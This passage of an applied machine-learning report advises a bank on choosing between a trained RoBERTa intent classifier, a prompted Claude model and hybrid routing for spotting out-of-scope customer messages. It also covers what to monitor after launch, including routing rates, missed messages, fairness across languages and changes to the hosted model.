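Udayagiri and colleagues found that 200 labelled messages were enough to choose a threshold whose F1 was, on average, within 0.6 points of the best. That is encouraging for overall accuracy, but 200 of the bank's messages would contain only about two out-of-scope ones, so the bank needs a separate collection of past out-of-scope messages to estimate $b$.

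### Which system to choose

| Situation | Choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stable labels, plenty of labelled data, fast answers needed | Trained classifier with a threshold | RoBERTa labels 96% of in-scope CLINC150 queries correctly, against 89% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and takes 2.4 ms |
| Labels that change often, or few labelled messages | Prompted model for every message | After a change of label list, Claude scores 94% and an unretrained RoBERTa 0%; this test did not measure rejection |
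| Out-of-scope messages are rare and false alarms are costly | Trained classifier, or routing of a small share | In the example, RoBERTa raises 24 false alarms and Claude 348 |
| Misses are very costly | Prompted model for every message, with people checking the flags | Claude misses 14 of 100 and RoBERTa 42, though a looser threshold could close much of the gap |
| A good classifier and a small, untrained language model | Routing of only the most uncertain messages | On BookData, F1 falls from 0.831 to 0.748 when UDRIL routes everything |
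| Messages from a new source | Prompted model for every message until the bank retrains the classifier | On OADP, Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.619 and the hybrid 0.485 |

Rodrigues and Vas also suggest a hybrid for noisy speech, in which the language model takes over when the classifier's confidence is low or the transcript is poor. They didn't test it. The evidence from degraded images is a reason not to rely on confidence alone.

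### What to monitor after launch

The bank should track the share of messages it routes and investigate a change in either direction. A rise may mean customers are asking about something new. A fall cuts cost and delay, but in the image experiment it came with lower accuracy.

Reviewing the routed messages won't uncover the out-of-scope messages that the classifier wrongly kept. In the 10% row of the example, RoBERTa keeps 8,920 messages, of which 10 are out of scope. A random sample of 100 would usually contain none of them. The bank could instead send all the kept messages to Claude overnight as a batch. If Claude's usual error rates hold, it would flag about 9 of the 10, along with about 313 in-scope messages. A reviewer would then read about 320 messages instead of 8,920. This would still miss out-of-scope messages that both models accept, so a small random sample remains useful.

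Routing may also make some customers wait longer than others, for example if the classifier is less sure about messages in a dialect or a second language. Udayagiri and colleagues compared routing rates by gender on the only dataset where they could and found almost no difference, 45.3% for women and 45.6% for men. The bank could make the same comparison by language, and between spoken and typed messages.

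The hosted model will also change at some point. Anthropic commits to keeping Haiku 5.5 available until at least 7 October 2027, and a replacement may reject more or fewer messages with the same prompt. The bank should keep a fixed set of labelled messages, including near out-of-scope ones, and rerun it before any change to the model, the prompt or the label list. Haiku 5.5 doesn't accept a non-default temperature, so the bank can't set it to zero to make answers more repeatable. It should first run the test several times with the old model to see how much the results vary by chance.
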